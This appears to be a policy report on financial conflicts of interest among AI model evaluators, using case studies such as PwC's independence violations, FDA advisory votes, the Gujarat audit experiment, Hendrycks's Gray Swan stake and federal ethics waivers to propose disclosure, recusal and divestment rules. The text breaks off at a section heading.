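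Evaluators should keep filing disclosures for 12 months after publication, the same period for which European platform auditors must refuse certain other work from the platform. A developer could reward a favourable report by hiring its author, investing in the evaluator or ordering more work. Outsiders could not tell an innocent follow-up contract from a reward, so the evaluator should add any such contract to the original report for readers to judge. Short-term red-teamers would need to report only a new job with the developer or a new investment in it.

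FrontierMath shows why disclosures should cover later work. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, lists a 2026 FrontierMath data audit among its projects with OpenAI. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems. So many corrections can change models' scores, but Epoch AI did not mention the audit in its note on them. Readers could learn from a dated disclosure entry whether the audit and the corrections were connected, and whether OpenAI had paid for any of the corrections.

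### What happened when PwC checked its own staff

PwC's experience is the best evidence of how badly self-reporting can fail. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that PwC settled SEC charges that January over more than 70 instances in which its partners, managers and pension fund had bought stock in companies the firm audited. The SEC ordered a wider review and appointed an outside lawyer, Jess Fardella, to supervise it.

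PwC first asked its professional staff to report their own violations. Staff reported 8,064 violations in about 36,000 responses, according to *Report of the Internal Investigation of Independence Issues at PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (Fardella, Hollander-Blumoff and colleagues, 2000). Of the firm's 2,698 partners, 1,301 (48%) reported at least one violation, averaging five each.

The review then tested whether these reports were complete. A computer randomly selected 200 partners and 200 other staff, who had to hand over three years of tax returns and more than two years of account statements. Teams of PwC auditors compared these documents with what each person had reported. The firm's lawyers first removed names from the documents so that the auditors would not know whose finances they were reading.

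Of the 200 partners, 155 (77.5%) had at least one unreported violation, even though they knew the SEC was overseeing the exercise. The figure for other staff was 8.5%. Partners faced wider restrictions and had more money to invest, which probably explains much of the gap.

Partners who had admitted a violation were no more reliable than those who had admitted none. Of the 83 who had admitted one, 65 (78%) had missed another, and of the 117 who had not, 90 (77%) had missed at least one. An evaluator therefore should not treat a form with several entries as more likely to be complete than a blank one.

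The total of 8,064 overstates the problem in some ways. The review counted five funds from one fund family as five violations and did not record how much money was involved. The merger that created PwC in 1998 caused 46% of the reported violations, because each firm's staff then had to avoid financial ties to the other firm's clients. Fardella and colleagues did not assess whether the violations had affected any audits, but they came across no such effect. PwC's leaders insisted that the firm's objectivity had never suffered, according to CNNfn's *SEC hits Pricewaterhouse* (2000).

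Most of the failures seem to have come from carelessness. People forgot what they owned, did not check the list of forbidden investments, or misunderstood the rules, though at least one person admitted breaking them on purpose. The magazine CFO reported that 6 of the 11 senior managers who oversaw PwC's independence programme had violations themselves.

An AI evaluator has far fewer companies to avoid than PwC did, so its staff should make fewer mistakes. But their stakes may be harder to recognise, because an investor in a venture fund may have no up-to-date list of the fund's holdings to check. Just over half of the violations PwC's staff reported involved mutual funds, even though those funds send regular statements.

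### Restricted lists, brokerage feeds and random checks

PwC's old system relied on staff to identify their own forbidden investments. Its new one required partners and managers to enter all their securities. Software checked the entries against a restricted list of companies and funds whose securities they could not hold, and sent an instruction to sell if it found a match. It matched securities by identification number because name searches had missed funds that appeared under slightly different names.

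An AI evaluator can do the same with a spreadsheet. It would list the developers the evaluator tests, their main competitors, their parent companies, and the cloud companies and investors known to own part of them. Private companies may not have a standard identification number, so the list should also include former names and any special vehicles that hold their shares. The lead evaluator would enter both funds, and someone else would check whether either one holds a stake in the developer.

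A brokerage feed automates part of this. The employee authorises a broker to send details of holdings and trades directly to the employer or a compliance company. The feed catches purchases that people forget to report, but it covers only the accounts they have linked. It would show the lead evaluator's index fund but probably miss the venture fund, SAFEs, carried interest and a spouse's account elsewhere. A small evaluator should therefore not make a feed its first expense.

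PwC spent $25 million upgrading its compliance system, according to the Journal of Accountancy, or about $640 for each of its roughly 39,000 professionals. Large firms still complain about the cost of such systems. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, has a new quality-control standard that takes effect on December 15, 2026. The PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment* (2026) reports that some audit firms consider the standard's requirement for an automated independence system overly prescriptive. The board did not include this requirement among the main ones it proposed to relax in June. The September amendments kept the December date, according to Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Amendments to Quality Control Standard* (2026).

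A ten-person evaluator needs somebody to read the documents but does not need an automated system. In such a small team, colleagues could guess whose accounts they were reading even with the names removed. An outside accountant could instead examine the tax returns and statements and tell the organisation only about undisclosed interests. At $300 an hour and six hours per person, checking all ten people would cost $18,000, or 0.45% of the invented firm's $4 million cash income.

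After checking everyone once, the firm could check the lead evaluator of each major evaluation, plus two other people picked at random each year. In a team of ten, two random picks a year would give each person a 20% chance of being checked in any year and about a 49% chance over three years. The director should go first, since staff will take the process more seriously if their boss has been through it. PwC also chose its senior managers to be checked first under its new system.

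Checkers also make mistakes. Fardella's team re-examined 30 of the files PwC's auditors had reviewed and found four violations the auditors had missed. A random check is therefore a good way to find out whether people take the form seriously, but it cannot guarantee that a particular form is complete.

Fines give firms another reason to check. In 2002 the SEC fined PwC $5 million in a case that included independence violations in 16 audits, according to GlobeSt's *SEC fines Pricewaterhouse Coopers 5m in Pinnacle and Avon violations* (2002). The case also included a charge that PwC had helped a client set up improper accounting reserves, so it is a poor guide to the likely fine for a hidden investment. Even if the whole fine had been for the independence violations, it would have come to about $310,000 per audit.

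Publicity may deter an evaluator more than a fine, because an evaluator's main asset is its reputation. US audit regulation has recently moved towards less publicity. Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update* (2026) reports that PCAOB staff will now generally recommend naming an audit client in a settlement only if the case involves alleged deficiencies in the audit work and meets a further condition. If an auditor's only offence was owning a forbidden stake, the client's investors might never learn which audit was affected. An AI register should name the evaluation whenever an evaluator corrects a disclosure.

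### Records that outsiders cannot see

Even a careful accountant can examine only the documents they are given. A private developer's share register and a venture fund's list of investors are not normally public, so a checker would need information from both the developer and the fund to confirm the lead evaluator's $25,000 stake. The developer could confirm that the fund owned its shares, but might not know who had invested in the fund. The fund manager could confirm that the lead evaluator had invested $100,000 and that 25% of the fund's value was in the developer.

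The people who keep these records could certify them in a signed statement, which a regulator or court could later hold against the signer if it proved false.

| Record | Who could certify it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Private developer's share register | The developer's finance chief | Who has invested in the funds on the register |
| Venture fund's holdings and investors | The fund manager or the fund's outside administrator | Changes since the last valuation |
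| Evaluator's shareholders and SAFE holders | The evaluator's director | What those investors own elsewhere |
| Free tokens and discounts | The developer's finance chief | What the evaluator would have bought with its own money |
| Side agreements about data, publication or future work | The heads of both organisations | Anything that both of them choose to hide |

Developers are the easiest to compel, because a law or contract can make certification a condition of using the evaluation. In Illinois they will also have a reason to cooperate, because they face the penalties for an invalid audit. A fund manager usually has no obligation to an evaluator, and may refuse to provide a certificate even if the lead evaluator asks for one as an investor in the fund.

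Certification could also give a developer private information about the people testing its models. If the evaluator sent the developer a list of its staff and their funds, the developer would learn who had money at stake and might pressure them. The outside accountant can avoid this by asking the developer for its shareholder list, comparing it with the staff's confidential forms, and reporting any matches only to the evaluator. If the developer refuses to share the full list, the accountant could send it a list that mixes the staff's funds with many they do not own.

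Side agreements are the hardest to verify because there may be no record of them. OpenAI's promise not to train on FrontierMath was verbal, and the public heard of it only because Besiroglu mentioned it. A certificate should therefore state that the written contract is complete and that neither side has made any other promise about data, publication or future work.

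## Choosing between disclosure, recusal and divestment

The hypothetical evaluation firm publishes its lead evaluator's $25,000 stake and has a colleague with no stake check the scoring. It could instead have only published the stake, replaced the lead evaluator, or asked them to sell. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies include disclosure. But experiments suggest that disclosure alone protects people less than one might expect, and can even leave them worse off.

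### How disclosure changes advice

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, paid 147 students to play a guessing game with six jars of coins. Students acting as estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, while those acting as advisers examined it closely and suggested a value in writing. Estimators earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but the rest earned more when the estimate was too high. In half of the groups with this conflict of interest, a note in large type under the suggestion told the estimator about it.

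Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reports the detailed results and a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and advisers who had to disclose a conflict wrote out the warning by hand.

| Average result | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
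| Coin jars: adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Coin jars: size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Coin jars: estimator's pay per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Houses: adviser's suggestion | $204,000 | $236,000 | $255,000 |
| Houses: estimator's estimate | $203,000 | $221,000 | $230,000 |
| Houses: estimator's pay per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

Advisers exaggerated more when the estimator knew about the conflict. In the house experiment, their suggestions were about $52,000 above their own private estimates, compared with $31,000 when the conflict was hidden. Estimators discounted the disclosed advice, but not enough. Disclosure raised the average suggestion by about $19,000 but the average discount by only about $14,000, and the estimators' pay fell by more than a third.

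The coin results are weaker. The drop in estimators' pay narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students also tended to undervalue the jars, so an inflated suggestion was sometimes closer to the truth than an honest one. The house experiment largely avoided this problem because people could estimate the prices fairly well.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore offer two explanations for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) describes later experiments that tested both explanations.

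People have trouble ignoring a number once they have seen it. In another experiment in the dissertation, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the figure came from a person trying to push their answer up or down, but this warning made no significant difference. Someone who reads a model's safety score and then a note about the evaluator's shares may likewise find it hard to adjust for the shares.

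Cain cautions against concluding that disclosure generally does harm. It is more likely to help experienced readers who know how much to discount, such as institutional investors or managers in government agencies. Advisers in the experiments were also anonymous, while an AI evaluator signs a report that rivals may later test. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that other experiments found that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm, but respond that disclosure works best in experiments that make the adviser's lying unrealistically obvious. Cain has a reputational stake in the original finding, but the point applies to AI evaluation, where a biased judgement may be sincere.

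A disclosure rule can also change what people own. Cain found that advisers may avoid situations they would have to disclose, even when this leaves them somewhat worse off. That is useful if an evaluator sells the stake, but harmful if they move it into a fund that the disclosure form does not cover. This is one reason to set the same dollar threshold for every way of holding a stake.

Disclosure is worth requiring, particularly for regulators and other evaluators who can use the information, but it should not be the only safeguard when one person's judgement decides the result.

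### How drug advisers with financial ties voted

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether to approve a drug. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared members' votes with their reported financial interests. The study covered 1,379 members and 15,739 votes at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

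Members with ties only to the drug's sponsor, the company seeking approval, had 1.49 times the odds of voting in the sponsor's favour as members with no ties, and those who sat on an advisory board only for the sponsor had nearly five times the odds. The Incidental Economist's *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) gives the same results as probabilities. The chance of favouring the sponsor was 52% for members overall, 63% for those tied only to the sponsor and 84% for those on its advisory board alone.

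Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had estimated odds of voting in the sponsor's favour that were 1.16 times those of members with no ties. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the result does not prove that these members were unbiased.

Shares were among the most common interests, at a quarter of reported conflicts. According to The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), members with a stake only in the sponsor were also more likely to favour it. The size of this effect is less clear. AJMC quotes the researcher as saying that support rose from 50% to 85% among members with an advisory role or an ownership stake, but the study's abstract gives a figure of that size only for advisory boards, so 85% is not a safe figure to cite for the effect of owning shares.

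The study cannot show that money changed anyone's vote. A company may invite experts onto its board because they already like its drug, and an expert may buy shares for the same reason. Other studies have found weaker links. A witness for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, testified that their own 2006 study had found only a "small" relationship between some conflicts and votes (CSPI, 2024). A study that the FDA commissioned in 2009 found no significant relationship. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reports on research that found little practical effect on vote outcomes.

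Individual members can be biased without often changing a committee's decision. At a typical meeting, about 13% of participants had a conflict. If each of them was 11 percentage points more likely to vote yes, the expected share of yes votes would rise by only about 1.4 points. An AI evaluation usually has one lead evaluator, so if that person has a conflict, there are no unconflicted colleagues to outvote them.

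### Owning one developer or all of them

The drug study suggests that a rule should be stricter about a stake in one developer than about a stake spread across the industry. Suppose one evaluator has $100,000 in the developer under test and another has $20,000 in each of five developers, including that one. A finding that lowers the tested developer's value by 1% costs the first evaluator $1,000 and the second $200. The second could also recover some of that loss if customers move to the other four companies.

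The advantage disappears when a decision affects the whole industry. A rule that lowered the value of all five developers by 1% would cost either person $1,000. FDA committees mostly vote on one company's product, so Pham-Kanter's results provide little evidence of how members would treat a restriction on every drug company.

A person who tests one model can usually keep a small holding spread evenly across developers. If they have $95,000 in one developer and $5,000 in another, the rule should treat the $95,000 as a stake in one company, because the $5,000 barely offsets it.

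### What the Gujarat experiment shows about pay

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants choose and pay the private firms that audit their pollution. Before the experiment, auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than the cost of taking the readings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state regulator. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of these plants, they made four changes:

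- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, compared with the $480 or so that other plants paid.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit. The changes reduced such reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors.

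The plants also polluted less. Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties from the regulator. Similarly, a truthful AI evaluation may be more likely to change a developer's conduct if a bad result has consequences.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. There is some separate evidence for paying auditors by accuracy. When this payment scheme began in the second year, reported pollution rose sharply at the plants under the new system compared with the others, which suggests that auditors became more honest.

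The experiment did not test share ownership. An auditor who owned part of a plant would still profit from a clean report, even if randomly assigned and paid from a central fund. Repeat readings could expose a false report whatever the auditor's motive, so they are the most relevant part of the package for an evaluator with a stake. Someone without a stake could rerun a random fifth of an AI evaluator's tests and rescore the answers.

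This would work better for some AI evaluations than for others. Two people can run the same cybersecurity test and compare scores, but they may honestly disagree about whether a developer's safety plan is adequate. A developer might also change the model before anyone could repeat the test.

Random assignment is harder still. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, all certified to do the same work. AI evaluators have different specialities, and a new one may need weeks to get secure access and learn the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when learning a client's books takes a lot of work. Longer assignments would suit AI evaluation, though they would also give personal ties more time to develop.

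### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

A financial stake can also give someone a reason to favour stricter testing. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required outside audits of large AI models. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, a start-up that sells AI security tools, and owned part of it.

Hendrycks testified for the bill on July 2, 2024, and Gray Swan launched publicly two weeks later. Critics suggested that Hendrycks could profit from the bill's audits. He replied on July 17 that Gray Swan did not plan to offer them. He said the audits would check whether a developer had done what it said it did, much as PwC might. On July 19, Pirate Wires (2024), a technology news site, published a detailed account of the possible conflict of interest.

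On July 25, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up the entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and remain as an unpaid adviser without equity. Hendrycks also posted about the decision on X, according to Fortune (2024). The governor vetoed the bill in September, so it never created a market for audits.

Some of the criticism went too far. Pirate Wires claimed that the lobbying arm had written the bill "in all but name", but quoted the group's senior policy counsel as saying that the group gave technical advice and that the senator and his staff made the final decisions. The site also corrected its description of how the bill would treat auditors.

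Its main and stronger argument was that a firm such as PwC would need test data for its audit, and Gray Swan's tools could supply it. Gray Swan answered that it was not and would not become a compliance auditing company, that its business did not depend on the bill, and that it took no position on the bill. This rules out selling the audits, but developers facing an audit might still have bought more testing tools.

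It is uncertain how much Hendrycks gave up. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, wrote that he gave away about $20 million in equity, but Gray Swan's statement gives no value and does not name a recipient. The statement also announces a decision to divest without confirming that the transfer was completed. An evaluator that relies on divestment should ask for written confirmation of the transfer date and the new owner of the shares.

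Hendrycks's divestment removed the financial motive but came late. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht considers the conflict "ultimately remedied" but argues that it reduced political support in the meantime. Hendrycks announced the divestment only six days after the Pirate Wires article, but more than three weeks after the testimony. If he had given up the shares before speaking for the bill, opponents would have had less to attack.

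Leicht wants a clearer separation between the companies that run evaluations and the people who campaign to make evaluations compulsory. He notes that the same donors often fund both. But complete separation would deprive lawmakers of advice from people who know how testing works. A narrower rule could let evaluators give evidence but require anyone who helps draft a testing requirement to give up stakes in companies likely to sell the tests.

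Hendrycks appears to have treated xAI, a developer, differently. He told TIME that he held no equity in the company, where he was a safety adviser, and took a salary of $1 a year to avoid conflicts. A disclosure form that covered only developers would therefore have shown no conflict, because it would have missed Gray Swan. Forms for people who work on testing policy should also cover companies that sell tests, audits or compliance tools.

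### Private shares and scarce experts

Hendrycks could leave Gray Swan quickly in part because he was willing to give up the value of his shares. Former employees of a developer may have most of their savings in shares they cannot yet sell. A rule requiring immediate divestment would in practice exclude these people or make them give those shares away.

An evaluator could instead promise to donate any gain to charity. Suppose a former employee has $400,000 in private shares and agrees to donate any increase in their value during the six months after the report. If a favourable report raised the value by 10%, they would donate $40,000 and gain nothing. But if a critical report lowered it by 10%, they would still lose $40,000. They would therefore still have a financial reason to avoid criticism, so the promise cannot replace recusal.

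Recusal depends on having someone else to do the work. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, examined 17 meetings of the committees that review opioids. The FDA sent 496 invitations to members, about 29 per meeting. Fifteen ended in recusal, and the agency granted one waiver. A small evaluation team, unlike a committee of 29, often cannot spare one person.

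Strict rules can also exclude the most knowledgeable people. The Searle Civil Justice Institute notes that the qualifications that make someone a good FDA adviser often lead to ties with drug companies. AI has the same problem and fewer experts. One version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits of AI developers, with a delay to give what a California State Assembly analysis called a "nascent industry" time to grow. Legislators then dropped the audits, which would have begun in 2030, according to a later Assembly analysis (California State Assembly, 2025).

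The shortage justifies exceptions for particular tasks, but evaluators could use it to keep making exceptions indefinitely. Brundage and colleagues want the field to grow quickly through accreditation, and to use subcontractors or groups of organisations where one auditor lacks the skills. An evaluator could be required to advertise the role before making an exception, and to look again for someone without a conflict within a year.

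It should also publish its criteria in advance. The FDA once had a public ten-step method for deciding whether a member had a conflict and could still take part. It withdrew the method in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026. GAO points out that the public therefore cannot tell whether the agency decides consistently.

The person with the stake should not be the one who chooses between disclosure, recusal and divestment. The Incidental Economist describes a survey in which more than 60% of medical residents said that gifts could not influence them, but only 16% believed the same of other residents. An evaluator who owns shares may be just as confident of their own impartiality. The director or an outside accountant could instead apply a fixed rule, which the evaluation organization could add to contracts alongside the recusal terms in AEF-1.

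### Whether to be stricter with lead auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose banning lead auditors from holding direct equity, which puts the strictest rule on the person with the most control over the report. This also excludes fewer experts than a general ban. If three people in a team of ten own shares in the developer, any of the other seven can still lead the audit, and all ten can work on it.

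However, the rule can be stricter on a small direct stake than on a large indirect one. A lead auditor who owned one Anthropic share would break the rule, while another with $1 million in Anthropic through a venture fund would only have to disclose it. A single listed share is easy to sell, so banning direct equity does little harm in that case. But the rule also needs a dollar limit on indirect stakes, or it will miss the larger conflict.

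A lead auditor with no financial stake could also serve as cover for a subcontractor who has one. Suppose the lead owns no shares in the developer but signs a report whose main finding comes from a subcontractor with $2 million invested in it. If the finding raised the developer's value by 1%, the subcontractor would gain $20,000. The lead's signature would be a weak safeguard if the lead lacked the expertise to challenge the finding.

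The lead's standard should therefore also apply to anyone whose opinion alone decides an important finding, just as red-teamers in that position must complete the lead's form. Someone with a stake could still suggest tests, explain the developer's systems and comment on the results, but a person without one would do the scoring. The report should state who did each part.

Recusal could fail if the only expert in the world who can interpret a result owns shares in the developer. The evaluator could then publish the finding with a prominent warning, or say that it could not reach an independent conclusion. The second option is better when the finding would clear a model for release. If the expert reports a serious danger, publishing with a warning makes more sense, because the finding goes against their financial interest.

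Former employees may still have friends at the developer, or grudges against it, after they sell their shares. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. A cooling-off period does not remove a financial stake, so former employees with shares would still need to follow the equity rule after the period ended.

### A decision table

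The table shows a possible rule based on these arguments. The dollar limits are matters of judgement. A person's stake includes those of a spouse, partner or dependents. The 5% is a share of net worth. "Publish" means listing the stake on the public form. Holdings in diversified funds that publish what they own count only when the exposure to one developer exceeds $10,000.

The hypothetical lead evaluator could keep the $25,000 venture stake and lead the work if their net worth was at least $500,000. If the two funds were their only assets, the stake would be about 8% of their wealth, and a colleague should lead instead.

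| Role | Type of stake | Size | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead evaluator, or anyone who alone decides an important finding | Direct, in the tested developer | Any | Divest first, or let someone else decide | Nobody can outvote this person, and including sole experts prevents a lead from acting as a front |
| The same people | Indirect, in the tested developer | $10,000 or less, and no more than 5% | Record confidentially | A 10% rise in the developer's value would bring at most $1,000 |
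| The same people | Indirect, in the tested developer | $10,001 to $50,000, and no more than 5% | Publish; a colleague with no stake checks the scoring | Readers may discount too little, so the result needs a check as well as a warning |
| The same people | Indirect, in the tested developer | Over $50,000 or over 5% | Recuse from deciding the result | Changing the lead is usually quicker than selling a fund stake |
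| The same people | Only in a competitor | Over $10,000 | Publish; a colleague with no stake checks the scoring | Pham-Kanter found no detectable bias from such ties, but AI has few competitors |
| Other team members and red-teamers whose work someone else checks | Direct or indirect | Up to $1 million | Report it and keep working; publish staff stakes over $10,000 and the number of red-teamers with stakes | A ban would exclude scarce experts whose errors a colleague can catch |
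| The same people | Direct or indirect | Over $1 million | Advise only; do not score results | Even a 1% change in value would be worth more than $10,000 |
| Directors and managers | Direct, or indirect above $10,000 | Any size within these limits | Recuse from choosing the lead, setting terms and approving the report | Others can usually make these decisions without delaying the work |
| Evaluation organisation | Direct, in the tested developer | Any | Divest or decline the evaluation | Moving one employee off the project cannot remove the organisation's own interest |
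| People drafting a testing requirement | In a company likely to sell tests, audits or compliance tools | Over $10,000 | Publish at once and divest before drafting | Hendrycks's later divestment did not prevent the earlier loss of trust |

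## Applying the rules to government AI advisers

Evaluators can choose whether to adopt a rule like the one in the decision table, but officials in the US executive branch are bound by law, and working on a matter that could affect a stake they hold can be a crime. Suppose the hypothetical lead evaluator leaves the firm to advise the White House on AI and keeps the $25,000 venture stake in the developer. Their legal status, the form they file, what they work on and any waiver they receive determine whether they may do the work and whether the public learns about the stake.

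### Employee, special government employee or representative

The government can take on an adviser in three ways. A regular employee is subject to all federal ethics rules. A special government employee does temporary work, paid or unpaid, for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. A representative sits on an advisory committee to speak for an industry or another interest group, and usually does not count as a government employee.

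The main conflict-of-interest statute, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, applies to both kinds of employee. It does not normally apply to representatives, who file no financial report and need no waiver because everyone is supposed to know whose interests they represent. A trade body's delegate has a known affiliation but may also own part of one member company through a fund, and nobody will have asked about that stake. An adviser's status also depends on more than the title "representative". The FDA appoints some nonvoting industry representatives as special government employees, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) contains a separate exemption for them.

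Special government employees can keep their outside jobs, which makes the status attractive to investors and executives. A private employer may pay them for time they spend working for the government, according to a letter from eight members of Congress published by Senator Warren's office (2025). A day counts towards the 130-day limit if the person receives pay for it or does more than trivial work, so a few hours of calls from home can count as a full day.

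### The public form and the confidential form

Senior officials file Form 278e, which anyone can request and gives the value of most assets in ranges. Many other officials file Form 450, which stays inside the government and lists assets but not their values. A special government employee normally files Form 278e only if they expect to work more than 60 days in a year and their position is above a set pay level. An unpaid adviser with direct access to the president may therefore file only Form 450.

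On Form 450, the lead evaluator would name the venture fund without giving the $25,000.

### What section 208 forbids

The statute applies when an official takes part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" in which they know they have a financial interest. It also covers the interests of a spouse, minor children and certain others, including any organisation the official serves. An official who remains a partner in a venture firm must therefore consider everything the firm owns.

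Giving advice counts as taking part, even if somebody else makes the decision, but minor help does not. In one of the regulation's examples, a personnel specialist who owns $20,000 of shares in a company under investigation may tell the investigators whether they can hire more staff. The rule applies only if the matter would have a direct and predictable effect on the official's financial interest, but the size of the gain or loss does not matter unless an exemption applies.

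The hardest term to apply is "particular matter", which depends on how narrowly a government action is focused. Awarding a contract to one developer is a particular matter involving specific parties. A rule for all frontier developers is a particular matter "of general applicability", because it affects an identifiable group without naming anyone. Both are covered, but broad policy that affects a large and diverse group is not. The regulation's examples are a rule for meat-packing plants, which is a particular matter, and a safety rule for every employer in the country, which is not.

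A policy can become a particular matter when it is carried out. A proposal for broad health-care reform is not one, but carrying out a section that limits drug prices is. By the same reasoning, an adviser with AI investments could probably help write a speech on economic growth, but would need an exemption or a waiver to draft a testing requirement for frontier models.

Officials may hold limited amounts of listed shares while working on matters of general applicability, but there is no general exemption for such matters. Special government employees on advisory committees also get an exemption for interests that come from their outside jobs. For example, a chemist at a drug company may advise on vaccine trial standards that affect the whole industry, as long as the standards have no special effect on the chemist's employer.

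That second exemption covers a salary but not shares. In another example, an engineer on a missile committee owns $20,000 of stock in their employer, a defence contractor, and needs a waiver or the separate exemption for small shareholdings. If the lead evaluator joined an AI committee while still working for the evaluation firm, the second exemption could cover their salary, but they would need a waiver for the venture stake.

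### The two kinds of waiver

Any official can ask for the first kind of waiver, under section 208(b)(1). They must describe the matter and fully disclose the interest to the person responsible for their appointment. To grant the waiver, that person must decide in writing, before the work begins, that the interest is too small to be likely to compromise the official's work.

The second kind of waiver, under section 208(b)(3), is only for special government employees on advisory committees. The person responsible for the appointment reviews the member's financial report and certifies that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. A member with a $50 million interest might qualify for this waiver but not the first kind if their knowledge was rare enough.

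An agency must give the public a copy of either kind of waiver on request, but it may withhold anything exempt from disclosure under freedom-of-information law. For committee members, the United States Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009) also limits the description of each interest to the detail required in the member's financial report. If the member filed Form 450, which does not include values, this provision gives the public no right to learn how large the interest is.

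| Adviser's status | Does section 208 apply? | Usual form | Waivers available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular employee | Yes | 278e if senior; 450 in many other posts | (b)(1) |
| Special government employee | Yes | 450, or 278e above the day and pay limits | (b)(1) |
| Special government employee on an advisory committee | Yes, with an exemption for outside employment | The same | (b)(1) or (b)(3) |
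| Representative | Normally no | None | None needed |

### How a $10 million stake could stay out of view

Suppose an unpaid adviser has $40 million in a private venture fund that keeps 25% of its value in one AI developer, giving the adviser $10 million of exposure to that developer. The adviser reports the fund on Form 450, which the public cannot see. If the fund is an excepted investment fund, filers do not have to list its holdings, so even the ethics officials who read the form may not learn about the developer unless they ask.

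The adviser could then work on broad AI policy without a waiver. If a narrower matter came up, they could stay out of it and tell a colleague, since the regulation does not generally require a written record of a recusal. The adviser might have followed every rule, but the public would not learn about the $10 million.

A waiver leaves a written record, so an adviser with a waiver can end up more visible than an adviser without one. But unless the agency posts the waiver online, outsiders have to know it exists before they can ask for it.

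### David Sacks's cryptocurrency waiver

David Sacks co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures and remained a partner there while serving as the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He was an unpaid special government employee. In a post that Senator Elizabeth Warren later quoted, he said he wanted to split his time evenly between Washington and Silicon Valley.

On March 5, 2025, the White House counsel, David Warrington, gave Sacks a waiver for the cryptocurrency industry. The Lever quotes it as covering "any conflict of interest regarding particular matters of general applicability". Under that wording, Sacks could help write rules for the whole industry but would have needed more than this waiver to work on a contract or an investigation involving one of his companies.

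Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency investments, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks personally. Weiss (2025) reports in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* that they had owned Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana, and that Sacks had held shares in Coinbase and Robinhood. Sacks had also invested in two well-known cryptocurrency funds and 90 other venture funds.

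They kept stakes in private cryptocurrency companies. These made up under 3.8% of Sacks's total investment assets, according to the waiver cited in Warren's letter to the Office of Government Ethics, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). Nearly all of that was in BitGo, which stores cryptocurrency for its customers (about 2.5% of his assets), and Lightning Labs, which develops software for Bitcoin payments (about 1.1%).

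A percentage makes a rich person's stake look small. *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?* (Shontell, 2025) puts Sacks's net worth at an estimated $2 billion. If his investment assets were worth the same amount, 3.8% would be $76 million, and a rule that raised the value of those companies by 1% would earn him $760,000. By contrast, an official with $30,000 in one listed company would be over the $25,000 limit for work on a general regulation. The White House was allowed to judge the interest against Sacks's wealth, but readers could not convert the percentage into dollars without knowing the total value of his investment assets.

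The 3.8% also seems to leave out some stakes held through other investments. Warren separately lists the Beldore Fund, which tracks the S&P 500, and AL Venture, a platform for investing in venture capital. Both held cryptocurrency assets or could buy them later. She asked the ethics office for the combined share of Sacks's assets that all of these interests represented.

Warren also asked whether Sacks had finished selling three holdings that he was "in the process of divesting" on March 5, and whether the price of some Sequoia funds was now fixed, as the waiver had anticipated. Someone who has agreed to sell an interest can still gain from good news until the price is fixed, so a disclosure form should give the date on which the holder stopped being exposed to the price.

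Warren's letter calls Sacks's financial report a 278e in one place and confidential in another, so it does not establish which form he filed. Either way, the report was not public when she wrote in May 2025, so outsiders could not check the waiver's figures against it.

### The AI waiver and the 449 investments

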